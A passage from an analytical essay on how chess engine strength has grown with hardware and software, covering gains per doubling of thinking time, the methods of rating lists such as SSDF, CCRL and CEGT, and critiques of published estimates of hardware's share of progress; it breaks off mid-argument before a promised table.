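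The first five doublings added 967 points and the last five added 661. If strength grew with the logarithm of computation, every doubling would add the same 163 points. Other forum members proposed curves in which the gain per doubling shrinks. Peter Österlund's first proposal used the logarithm of the number of doublings, which is in effect the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. He and Adam Hair also fitted curves that approach a maximum rating. The table shows what each formula gives after *k* doublings from 512 nodes.

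| Formula for the rating | After 5 doublings (measured: 2,467) | After 10 (measured: 3,128) | After 20 (extrapolated) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 1,500 + 163*k* | 2,314 | 3,128 | 4,756 | None |
| 1,500 + 2,350 ln(1 + *k*/10) | 2,453 | 3,129 | 4,082 | None |
| 6,028 exp(−12.48/(*k* + 8.95)) | 2,464 | 3,120 | 3,917 | 6,028 |
| 1,495 + 2,996(1 − exp(−*k*/12.8)) | 2,464 | 3,119 | 3,863 | 4,491 |

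The data rule out the straight line but not the other three formulas, which stay within the margins of error at both measured points. Those three imply very different limits on chess skill. Österlund tested his last formula by adding random errors of about 10 points to the measurements, which moved the estimated maximum by only about 116 points. He thought the choice of formula was a bigger source of error, and the table supports this. When Dailey added two more doublings and refitted the same type of curve, he got a maximum of about 4,180.

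Laskos's formula for Komodo instead makes the gain from a doubling a power of the thinking time, 100 × *t*^(−0.15), where *t* is seconds per move before the doubling. Each doubling is worth about 90% of the one before, so although the gain never reaches zero, all future doublings together add only about ten times as much as the next one. *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* gives another of his formulas, this one for Houdini 3, in which the gain is about 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the nodes per move. These gains also add up to a finite total, about 1,700 points beyond four million nodes per move.

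A later test, *Doubling of time control* by the forum member fastgm, covers a wider range of thinking times. Fastgm played 3,000 games with Komodo 9.3 for each of eight successive doublings of thinking time. The gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. Each gain was smaller than the one before, by about 14% on average, a faster decline than Laskos's formula for Komodo implies.

Laskos had expected that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, a doubling would bring Komodo no gain in self-play and every game would end in a draw. But in 2020 he wrote in the same thread, *Doubling of time control*, that he would no longer make general statements about the gain from a doubling, because it depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. He added that even a perfect player might have a lower rating than some imperfect ones, because it would have no reason to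 choose moves that tempt weaker opponents into mistakes.

### Engines with neural networks

Engines that use neural networks also need computation for training. An engine such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains its network by playing games against itself, then uses more computation to search during each game. Better hardware can improve either stage, but the ladders above measure only the effect on search.

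Andy Jones studied both stages in 2021 using Hex, a board game in which draws are impossible. He trained AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Strength grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, then levelled off near perfect play. In the linear range, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games, an advantage of 120 Elo points. Jones also found that training could partly replace search, and vice versa. With ten times more training, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Hex on small boards is much simpler than chess, but these results show that when draws are impossible, gains don't have to fade steadily from the start.

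Early results for chess looked much less favourable. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In 2018 one of its users, Cscuile, in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported gains of only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Gains this small are hard to measure, because even with 70% draws a tester would need more than 5,000 games to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. The result also comes from a single network, so it is weak evidence of what later networks could do with the same search.

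Stockfish adopted a neural-network evaluation in 2020. In *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, Schröder (2021) tested Stockfish 14 at one second per move against copies of itself with more time. The copy with two seconds won 133 games, lost 26 and drew 841, a gain of 37 points. The gain over the one-second copy was 70 points with four seconds and 87 with eight. Komodo Dragon 2.5, which also uses a neural network, gained 51 points from twice the time and 99 from four times. Stockfish 9, which had no neural network, gained 83 points from one doubling at a similar speed.

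Kaufman pointed out that Schröder had chosen openings that left the two sides almost exactly equal, which increased the number of draws. He suggested that the same doubling might be worth 100 points or more with openings that gave one side a clear advantage. The Stockfish project's data support his general point, but not a figure that high. In one set of matches, Stockfish 14 played the newer Stockfish 17, which had 60 seconds per game plus a small increment. When the testers doubled Stockfish 14's time from 240 seconds to 480, it gained 42 points with unbalanced openings but only 12 with balanced ones.

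The project also uses a measure that gives less weight to draws. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. The testers count the pairs of games that each engine wins overall, counting a 2–0 result twice and ignoring pairs that finish level. A tenfold ratio between the two engines' totals equals 100 points. On this measure, the same doubling of Stockfish 14's time added 48 points with unbalanced openings and 53 with balanced ones, so the ratio of won to lost pairs improved about threefold in both cases. The large difference in ordinary Elo came mainly from how many pairs finished level.

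Gains still decline on the draw-resistant scale, but more slowly. Against Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds per game, Stockfish 14 gained 66 to 72 points per doubling as its own time rose from 10 seconds to 40, and about 50 points when its time doubled from 240 seconds to 480. In ordinary Elo with balanced openings, the corresponding gains fell from 49 points to 12.

Stronger versions of Stockfish also seem to gain less from extra time even with unbalanced openings. In very fast games, a 20% time advantage was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15. If the gain grows with the logarithm of time, these gains equal about 145 and 93 points per doubling. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, still gained about as much as Stockfish 7. The clear drop came with version 13, so the neural network itself seems unlikely to be the cause.

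The Stockfish results show that extra computation still makes an engine better at winning difficult positions and saving bad ones, even when its ordinary rating hardly changes. Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that today's top engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past. That may be close to true for long games from balanced openings, which nearly always end in a draw.

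## How fast have chess programs improved, and how good are the measurements?

Grace estimates that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. On the longest-running rating list, the top rating also rose by an average of 50 points a year from 1984 to 2023, but unevenly. It rose by almost 60 points a year until 2006, then by more than 300 points in about two years, and by about 23 a year after that. Some of this pattern arose because testers changed their computers, the programs' opponents and the level of the whole scale over those years.

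### From the 1950s to Stockfish 19

Nobody rated the first programs in regular play, so their ratings are later guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces the usual starting point, about 800 in 1957, to a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that appears to give no source. Another unsourced chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a whole game. Coles calculated a gain of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994, but there is little reason to trust the early points on that line.

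The record becomes more reliable in 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its rating list. In the table below, the latest SSDF ratings come from Sandin's announcement, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (2023), and the 1984 rating comes from a reader's reply to it. The 2008 rating comes from ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, and the 2020 rating from *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020). For 2026, the table uses a different list, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026).

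| Date | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Probably Alex Bernstein's program | About 800 | Moravec's chart |
| 1980 | The best programs | About 2,000 | Grace's summary |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | SSDF |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2,700 | Yudkowsky's list |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | SSDF |
| September 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | SSDF |
| July 2020 | Stockfish 11 | 3,558 | SSDF |
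| December 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29 | 3,586 | SSDF |
| February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3,612 | CEGT |

The apparent fall between 1980 and 1984 comes from comparing different kinds of machines. The best machines of 1980 included the special-purpose Belle, while the Novag was a home chess computer with a 4-megahertz processor. SSDF tested machines that people could buy, so its record starts well below the strongest machines of the day.

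AI Impacts compared the ratings of each year's top program on the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018 with a straight line and found no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The one jump that stood out, in 2008, was equal to four years.

Stockfish 19, the newest version, came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Its developers put the gain over version 18 at up to 44 points. Pohl (2026), who runs much longer games than most testers, measured 30. By 5 December, the best development version in Pohl's tests had gained another 15.

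### How the lists work

Rating lists are made by using software to find the ratings whose expected scores best fit a table of actual results. Only the differences between ratings affect the fit, so someone has to choose the overall level. Pohl, for example, sets Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rates every other program relative to it.

The list also depends on a chain of games between machines close enough in strength to take points off each other, because it measures large gaps by adding up many smaller ones. The Novag of 1984 is rated 1,955 points below the leader of 2023. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 77,000 games against that leader, so no direct match could measure the gap.

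SSDF runs its games at the pace of serious human tournaments. Each side has two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, and the two programs run on separate computers, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. SSDF has kept the thinking time constant while moving to faster computers. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six successive machines, from a 90-megahertz Pentium to an eight-core AMD Ryzen at 3.6 gigahertz. Clock speed multiplied by the number of cores rose 320-fold from the first to the last. An SSDF rating therefore measures a program on a particular machine, and the rise in the top rating reflects both faster hardware and better software. It also reflects opening books, because SSDF's testers give each engine a book of prepared moves that suits it.

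The volunteers who run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which dates from 2005, try to keep computation constant by adjusting the thinking time on their different computers to match a reference machine. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the current standard as 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. When Grace wrote, it was 40 moves in 40 minutes on an older AMD Athlon, so the testers seem to have cut the time roughly in line with the faster chip. On CCRL's list for blitz, or very fast chess, all engines share a general opening book of up to 12 moves and may not think during the opponent's turn (CCRL, 2026). A rise in CCRL's ratings for a given number of processor cores should therefore come mostly from software.

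The adjustment is imperfect because testers compare their computers by the speed of Stockfish 10, which had no neural network. If a newer processor speeds up network arithmetic more than it speeds up Stockfish 10, today's neural-network engines get more computation than the rule is meant to give them.

CEGT, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament, also began in 2005. Games for its main list now allow each side ten minutes plus five seconds per move. By February 2026 the list included 2.1 million games, compared with 164,540 on SSDF's list at the end of 2023. SSDF's slower games are closer to real tournament chess, but it can play fewer of them, so its ratings are less precise. Stockfish 16 entered SSDF's list with 200 games, 40 against each of five opponents, and a 95% margin of about 50 points either way. Stockfish 18's margin on CEGT's list was 11 points after 2,800 games.

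### Ratings without human opponents

Since testers choose the level of each list, one program can have very different ratings at the same time. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tests every version of Stockfish since 2016 at three speeds. CCRL runs extra lists for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank much as Good had proposed, and for Chess324, a milder version that leaves the kings and rooks in place. Stockfish 18 had these ratings in 2026:

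| List | Conditions | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 8 seconds per game plus increment | 3,553 |
| CEGT | 10 minutes plus increment | 3,612 |
| Computer Chess Index | 1 minute plus increment | 3,627 |
| Computer Chess Index | 2 minutes 24 seconds plus increment | 3,665 |
| CCRL | Chess324 | 3,829 |
| Pohl | 30 minutes plus increment, unbalanced openings | 3,875 |
| CCRL | Fischer random chess | 4,093 |

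The range is 540 points, equivalent to more than ten years of progress at 50 points a year, but none of it reflects actual progress. The gap between two engines varies much less from list to list. Dragon 3.3, an engine from the Komodo family, trails Stockfish 18 by exactly 95 points on both of the CCRL lists in the table, although the two lists' ratings for Stockfish differ by 264 points. The gap for another engine, Clover 9.1, is less consistent, at 63 points on one list and 82 on the other. Joining a rating from one list to a later rating from another, as the last row of the historical table does, risks an error of hundreds of points.

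SSDF once tied the level of its ratings to human play. It lowered the whole list by a total of about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000, because the top ratings had become too high compared with people's (Chessprogramming wiki, *SSDF*). A graph of the ratings as first published would therefore understate the machines' gains against one another by up to 280 points, or more than five years of progress at the usual pace. The corrections also suggest that gains against other machines overstated the gains against people.

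Adjustments to the ratings also affect estimates of when programs overtook people. AI Impacts puts the date in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 on SSDF's list and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2,851. If SSDF had not cut its ratings in 2000, programs would have passed Kasparov's rating a few years earlier. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't settle the date, because one short match is weak evidence of overall strength.

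Top engines now play almost entirely against other engines, and nobody can make that correction any more. Pohl avoids the issue by calling his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, and says no realistic human ratings exist for engines at this level.

### Leaders that lose points

Some changes in the rating lists don't reflect changes in how well programs play. Grace noticed that the ratings of CEGT's top engines all fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The engines of 2011 were still available and had not become weaker, so CEGT had presumably changed its method. CCRL's ratings also changed abruptly late in the period Grace studied. Banks, who works on that list, told her that the most likely cause was experiments with the rating method.

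Grace found it odd that SSDF's top rating fell about as often as it rose between 2009 and 2012. Luck may be part of the explanation. When several engines are close and each has played only a few hundred games, the leader's rating is probably a little above its true strength, and further games tend to lower it. Deep Rybka 3 started at 3,238 and had fallen to 3,202 on the later list that Yudkowsky used. Stockfish 11 fell from 3,558 in July 2020 to 3,529 in December 2023 on the same type of machine. Leela lost 24 points in late 2023 after 300 more games. Each drop equals about six months of ordinary progress, which is enough to distort a year-by-year comparison but not one over decades.

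Changing opponents also makes ratings harder to compare. When SSDF introduced its Ryzen machine in 2017, it linked the new ratings to the old ones by having Komodo 11 on the new computer play older engines on the old computer. A forum user, Milos, complained in *In case you missed it* that Komodo's rating of 3,406 came from 320 games against such opponents, two of which were earlier versions of Komodo. Some games like these are needed to link the ratings, but the complaint about this mix of opponents is fair, since a program's margin over outdated opponents may not predict its results against current ones.

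### Self-play inflation

Stockfish's developers measure progress by playing new versions against old ones. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that these tests showed a gain of 631 points between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, or about 79 points a year. On CCRL's list, where both versions played many other engines, the gap was 379 points, or about 47 a year.

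A likely reason is that two versions of an engine share most of their code and so have many of the same blind spots. Neither can easily exploit these in the other, so the games are decided by what the programmers have improved. A different engine does exploit them, and it takes points from both versions, which makes the two look more similar. Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* cites an observation by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, that strength depends mostly on a player's worst moves. If so, a shared weakness can matter a great deal against other engines and hardly at all in self-play. The developers also keep the changes that win matches between versions, so they select for the same thing they measure.

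The 252-point difference between 631 and 379 may not come entirely from the choice of opponents, because thinking time also affects the measured gain. The Computer Chess Index measured a gain of 521 points from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18 at its fastest speed, but only 348 and 356 at its two slower ones, using the same processor and set of openings. The difference is therefore an upper limit on the effect of self-play, unless the games that produced the 631 and 379 figures had similar time controls.

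There is a smaller discrepancy between the project's release notes and Pohl's tests. The notes give gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17 and up to 44 for 19 over 18, for a total of up to 136. Pohl found a gain of 94 points between versions 16 and 19. His tests are also matches between versions of Stockfish, so self-play inflation can't explain the difference. It is probably because his games were longer and the release notes give maximum gains.

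Frequent draws shrink the rating gaps between strong programs, as they do in tests of extra thinking time. SCCT, another rating list, reports that 92% of games among its leading engines, most of which derive from Stockfish, end in draws. On SSDF's December 2023 list, Stockfish 12 to 16, which cover almost three years of work, are within 35 points of one another. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 50 points, so SSDF's results can't establish the order of the five versions. On the Computer Chess Index, the gap between Stockfish 12 and 16 is 189 points in the fastest games and 91 in the slowest.

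So the slowdown on SSDF's list since 2008 is partly an effect of the rating scale. Pohl's openings give White an advantage, and each engine plays both sides of them, which keeps draws down to 63%. Even with these openings, Stockfish took over three years to gain 94 points between versions 16 and 19, or about 29 points a year. Progress in rating points does seem to have slowed, though by less than SSDF's results suggest.

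### The jump of 2008

The most conspicuous jump in SSDF's record came from faster hardware and a newer program at the same time. In 2008 SSDF moved its top programs from a single-core AMD Athlon to the faster, four-core Intel Q6600. On the list of 26 September 2008, Deep Rybka 3 ranked first with 3,238 points, 336 more than Rybka 1.2 had in 2006. At the usual rate, the gain over two years would have been 100 points.

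Grace pointed out that the jump in SSDF's top rating coincided exactly with its change of computer. Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the same time, so SSDF's list alone can't show how much of the jump came from the new hardware. The CCRL and CEGT lists help to separate the two causes, because they did not change their hardware at that time and their top ratings jumped too. SSDF's jump was the largest by roughly 120 points, which is also how much the average program on its list gained from the new machine.

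Subtracting 120 from 336 leaves 216 points from better software in about two years. That is still twice the normal pace, which includes gains from hardware. AI Impacts' four-year jump shrinks to about two years. With Deep Rybka 3's later rating of 3,202, the software's share falls to 180 points.

This subtraction assumes that the machine would have helped every program equally, which isn't quite right. Engines with "Deep" in their names could use several cores. This didn't help on the Athlon, but on the Q6600 a program without that ability could use only one of the four cores. Some of the gain therefore required both the new program and the new computer, and subtraction can't divide that part between them.

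SSDF has since tested some programs on both the Q6600 and the newer Ryzen, which is a much better way to measure the effect of changing machines. In the December 2023 results, the programs rated higher on the Ryzen by 79 points for Arasan 23.4, 74 for Pedone 3.1, 58 and 28 for two versions of The Baron, and 30 for Chiron 5.01, an average of 54. The individual margins of error are about 30 to 70 points, so the differences between programs may be due to chance.

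### How fast was Deep Blue?

To estimate the return to hardware, forecasters need to know a program's computing power as well as its rating. Yudkowsky's comparison gives Deep Blue 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and Deep Rybka 3, rated 500 points higher, only 2.4 billion, but neither figure measures the computing power relevant to the comparison.

Deep Blue was an IBM parallel computer with 480 special-purpose chess processors attached. The general-purpose part ran the first plies of each search, and the chess processors did the rest, generating moves and scoring positions directly in their circuits. A floating-point figure covers only the general-purpose part and leaves out the chess processors, which did nearly all the searching. The June 1997 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers lists Deep Blue at 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second on a linear-algebra test,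 so 11.8 is probably that number with a digit missing.

The figure of 2.4 for Deep Rybka is the Q6600's clock rate in gigahertz. Each of the chip's four cores can complete up to four double-precision operations per cycle, so its peak is 4 × 4 × 2.4, or about 38 billion operations per second, over three times the figure for Deep Blue. A real workload would reach less than the peak, but the Q6600 would still rank above Deep Blue.

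But neither program relied on floating-point arithmetic, so positions examined per second are a better guide. Deep Blue examined about 200 million. Rybka's speed has to be estimated. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives a speed of 9.2 million positions per second for CCRL's reference processor, whose four cores run at 3.5 gigahertz, or about 1,500 clock cycles per position. At the same rate, the Q6600's four cores would examine about 6 million positions per second. Older chips do less work per cycle, so the true number was probably lower.

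| Measure | Deep Blue | Deep Rybka 3's computer | Rybka's computer relative to Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's figures | 11.8 billion | 2.4 billion | One fifth |
| Floating-point operations per second | 11.4 billion, without the chess processors | 38 billion at peak | Three times |
| Positions per second | About 200 million | About 6 million, estimated | One thirtieth |

On the most relevant measure, the corrected comparison supports Yudkowsky's conclusion more strongly than his own numbers did. Rybka was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue with perhaps a thirtieth of the search. A factor of 30 is about five doublings, or 300 points if each doubling adds 60, as Deep Blue's engineers assumed. With equal search, Rybka's lead would be about 800 points. But Deep Blue's circuits did some things quickly that software does slowly, so its designers may have accepted a less selective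 search than they would have programmed for an ordinary computer.

The ratings are a larger weakness. The best-known evidence of Deep Blue's strength is its six-game match against Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800 at the time. Its score of 3½ out of 6 implies a rating 58 points higher than his, or nearly 2,860, which would cut Rybka's lead from 500 points to about 340. With two wins, three draws and a loss, the 95% range for Deep Blue's rating runs from about 140 points below Kasparov's to 310 above. Deep Rybka's rating comes from games against other programs, and SSDF had last corrected the overall level of its rating list in 2000. The comparison supports the claim that software improved a lot between 1997 and 2008, but it doesn't establish by how many points.

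### What nodes per second leave out

Positions per second are a better measure than floating-point operations for Deep Blue, but they depend on the program as much as on the machine, so they can make newer hardware look slower. The AMD 5950X, a good consumer processor from 2020, ran an older Stockfish at 78 million positions per second on 16 cores, or about 5 million per core. In Pohl's tests, a 16-core AMD laptop processor of a later generation plays 31 games at once, and Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions per second in each, or roughly a million per core. Pohl switches off the chip's automatic speed boost, which explains some of the difference, but much of it must come from the newer program doing more work on each position.

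DeepMind's AlphaZero is a more extreme case. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its large neural network took far longer to judge each position, but its judgements were good enough that AlphaZero could examine far fewer positions.

People can still use nodes per second to compare computers if they run the same program on each. CCRL's testers do this with Stockfish 10, and Stockfish 17.1 added a speed-test command for the purpose. But the result depends on how well the code suits the chip. Stockfish's developers used to offer separate downloads for processors with different vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Version 19 detects which of these instructions the processor supports and picks the fastest code automatically.

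No such test works across different kinds of hardware. Leela Chess Zero runs its network on graphics processors, while Stockfish runs on CPUs. In the leading engine championship, Stockfish may use 512 CPU threads and Leela eight high-end graphics cards. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether that was fair. There is no obvious answer, because matching the machines by price, power use or peak arithmetic speed would give a different result each time. SSDF has the same problem. Its top two entries in December 2023, Leela at 3,586 and Stockfish at 3,582, ran on different types of processor, so their order depends on which graphics card and which Ryzen the testers used.

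### Computation before the game begins

All the measures so far count only the computation an engine uses while playing. Modern engines also depend on a great deal of computation that developers did beforehand.

The largest part goes into training neural networks. Most leading engines now use a design called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which Yu Nasu developed in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A normal network would have to process the whole board for every position, which is far too slow for an engine that examines hundreds of thousands of positions per second. NNUE avoids most of this work. Its inputs are simple facts such as "there is a white knight on g1", and each has a list of numerical weights. The first layer adds up the lists for all the facts that are true. When the knight moves to f3, the engine just subtracts the list for g1 and adds the one for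 f3. Only the later layers, which are small, need a full calculation. The first layer can be very large without slowing the engine much, because one move changes only a few inputs.

Stockfish adopted NNUE with version 12 in September 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation altogether with version 16.1 in February 2024. The Computer Chess Index rates version 12 above version 11 by 168 points in its fastest games, 105 at one minute and 90 in its slowest. Komodo's developers also adopted NNUE, and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) puts their new version, Dragon, more than 100 points above the best Komodo without it. Yet on SSDF's 2023 list, Stockfish 12 leads Stockfish 11 by only 18 points, which is within the margins of error.

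The network in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, so some of the computation used to train Leela also contributed to Stockfish. AlphaZero shows roughly how computation for training compares with computation for play. DeepMind generated AlphaZero's training games by running 5,000 of Google's AI chips for about nine hours, a total of about 45,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero played matches on four chips, so the same number of chip-hours would have let it play continuously for about 15 months.

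If an engine from 2019 and one from 2026 play on identical computers with equal time, any gain from training counts as software progress. But developers could train engines on such a large scale only because computation had become cheap. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress on CCRL's list therefore comes from better hardware, which made more training possible.

Testing code changes also takes computation, and volunteers lend Stockfish's developers their computers to do it. Most changes add a few Elo points at best. If 60% of games end in draws, reducing the margin of error to plus or minus two points takes about 46,000 games.

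Endgame tables are an older way of computing in advance. Programmers work backwards from final positions to find the result of every position with a small number of pieces, and an engine can then look up the result instead of searching for it. Tables for up to seven pieces take 140 terabytes, and *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that they add about 50 points. SSDF's machines had tables for up to five pieces around 2000, and its Ryzen has them for up to six, so a little of the rise on its list may come from larger disks.

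Opening books also store the results of earlier analysis. According to the same post, their effect on ratings is small and has probably shrunk as engines have become better at finding good opening moves themselves. Stored traps, which Good worried could give a machine a "hollow victory" over a grandmaster, therefore explain little of the ratings of today's engines. Good's distinction between calculation and stored knowledge is harder to apply to NNUE, where the stored knowledge is a set of weights that the engine uses in almost every position it evaluates.

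## How much of the rise does the historical record credit to hardware?

Grace concluded in 2013 that hardware could account for about half of the progress in computer chess. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess performance. Both estimates come from programs run on the computers of their day, so hardware and software improved together throughout the data. Thompson and colleagues could therefore have found 88% even if faster computers had added nothing to playing strength. Grace's estimate also changes a great deal depending on the inputs.

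### Grace's subtraction

Grace's method does not require knowing which computer each program ran on. She reasoned that the general pace of hardware improvement is roughly known, and that one can often assume programmers used up-to-date machines. Software's contribution is then whatever remains after subtracting hardware's:

software gain per year = total gain per year − (points per doubling of speed ÷ years per doubling).

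Grace estimated the total rise at about 50 rating points a year. Her report doesn't show the calculation of hardware's share for chess, but it gives several estimates of the gain from doubling processor speed. Forum users had a rule of thumb of 60 points, and experiments with Belle imply about 77. If speed doubled every eighteen months, as in the popular version of Moore's Law, a gain of 60 points per doubling would have added 40 points a year, or 80% of the total. A gain of 77 points would have added about 51 a year, enough to account for the whole rise without any contribution from software.

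Neither result is near half. With an eighteen-month doubling time, hardware accounts for half the rise only if each doubling adds 37.5 points. Grace's report includes values near or below that. The forum rule gave 40 points for doubling the number of processors, and her analysis of SSDF's 2008 change of machine attributed at most 30 points to doubled processor speed.

The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the number of positions that chess programs examined per second grew by 38% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. The table shows hardware's share of a 50-point yearly gain under each combination.

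| Value of a doubling | Doubling every 18 months | Every 2 years | Every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points (most that Grace left for processor speed in 2008) | 40% | 30% | 28% |
| 40 points (forum rule for doubled processors) | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| 60 points (forum rule for doubled speed) | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| 77 points (Belle) | 103% | 77% | 72% |

A share of one half is near the middle of the table, but nothing in the table supports it over the other values. The last column is probably the best, since it comes from chess programs rather than a general rule about chips. The two lower rows are better evidence than the upper ones, whose figures of 30 and 40 points either include the effect of extra processors or come from subtracting one rough estimate from another. The lower rows of the last column suggest that hardware's share was 56% to 72%, somewhat above Grace's figure.

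Hardware's share also depends on the total rise used. Thompson and colleagues' programs gained 37.6 points a year, not 50, over a period that starts in 1957. The same 28 to 36 points a year from hardware would be 74% to 95% of that smaller total. Grace called the estimates "very noisy", which seems right. She concluded only that they were consistent with about half, not that half was the best estimate.

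The method also assumes that each doubling of hardware speed added the same amount to playing strength throughout the forty years. For a single engine, the gain shrinks with each doubling. If it also shrank across successive programs, hardware accounted for a larger share of the rise in the early decades than in the later ones, and no single percentage describes the whole period.

### Software progress on equal hardware

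Any error in the hardware estimate also changes the remainder, so the subtraction can't establish that software improved at all. Grace therefore looked for direct evidence of software improvement. On CCRL's list, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had a rating of 2,892. Rybka 4.1 had 3,102 on equivalent hardware, a difference of 210 points, though Grace's text gives it as 204. Komodo CCT, the highest-rated engine using the same number of processors, was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1.

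A gain of 256 points over the seven years to 2013 is about 37 a year, nearly three-quarters of the long-run rate for hardware and software together. Grace warned against extending this pace to earlier decades, since almost all the gain after 2006 came in one jump. She argued only that if software contributed this much in recent years, it would be surprising for hardware to have produced virtually all the progress before then.

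A longer comparison leads to a similar conclusion. brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports a test that Bob Hyatt, who wrote the open-source engine Crafty, described in 2010. On the same hardware, Crafty 23.4 was 360 points stronger than version 10.18, from 1995, a gain of 24 points a year over fifteen years. Subtracting that from a total gain of 50 points a year leaves 26 for hardware, or just over half.

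This calculation reverses Grace's by measuring the gain from software and attributing the remainder to hardware. It is probably the best support for her figure, because the measurement covers a long period and doesn't depend on a guess about chip speeds. But it subtracts one engine's progress from the total gain of each year's best engine. Different programs held the lead over the years, so the best software may have improved faster than Crafty did. On the other hand, self-play may have inflated Crafty's gain.

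Grace also looked for a burst of software progress after programmers began publishing their source code. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini was then top of the rating lists, said that programmers twenty years earlier had to invent every part of an engine themselves. He credited two open-source engines, IPPOLIT and Stockfish, with much of Houdini's strength. But Grace found no general acceleration in the ratings she had, which showed decades of steady gains, a jump in 2008 and then almost no progress. Shared code may have helped other programmers catch up with the leader more than it helped the leader advance, although changes in the lists' methods make those last few years hard to interpret.

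### The 88% figure

Thompson and colleagues gathered their data by hand from books, tournament reports, rating lists and programmers. The collection runs from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They measured computing power in positions per second. For the 31 programs with both figures, the straight line that fits best is

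rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

Each tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points (standard error 16), or about 73 per doubling.

The 88% is this line's R-squared. The calculation uses the sum of the programs' squared distances from the line and the sum of their squared distances from the average rating. R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the first sum to the second, so it would be 1 if every program were exactly on the line. Here the programs were typically about 180 points from the line, nearly five years of progress at 37.6 points a year, but R-squared is still 0.88 because the ratings cover such a wide range.

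Thompson and colleagues treated the R-squared of 88% as computing power's share of the improvement and attributed the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvement that did not depend on computing power. But R-squared measures how closely the points follow a line, not how much of a rise one cause produced.

The results for the board game Go show the difference between R-squared and hardware's share of the gains. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess, yet R-squared was only 0.49. Computing power in Go grew by about 0.29 orders of magnitude per year. Multiplying that by 246 gives 71 points a year, or 85% of the 84 points that Go programs gained annually. The same calculation for chess gives 34 of 37.6 points, or 90%. If the slopes measured cause and effect, hardware's share would therefore be about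 the same in both games. R-squared is much lower for Go because individual programs are more widely scattered around the fitted line.

The paper also fits a power law, in which the rating is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.05. This is less useful for chess, partly because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing any expected result. The formula also implies that a doubling of computing power raises the rating by 3.5%, which is 53 points for a program rated 1,500 and 106 for one rated 3,000. In the fixed-software experiments, however, the gains shrank as programs became stronger.

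### Two causes that rise together

The larger problem is that programmers were improving their algorithms over the same sixty years in which computers became faster. Suppose that the true relation is

rating = constant + *h* × log₁₀(computing power) + *s* × year,

where *h* is the gain from a tenfold faster computer with the same software, and *s* is the yearly gain from better software on the same computer. If researchers leave the year out of the regression, computing power gets credit for any software gains that came at the same time.

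The size of this error follows from two of the paper's results. Computing power grew by 0.14 of a tenfold step per year, and the calendar year explained 88% of its variation. Dividing 0.88 by 0.14 gives 6.3 years, the average difference in date that goes with a tenfold difference in computing power. A regression on computing power alone therefore gives a slope of *h* + 6.3*s*. The table shows three very different histories of computer chess that would all produce the reported slope.

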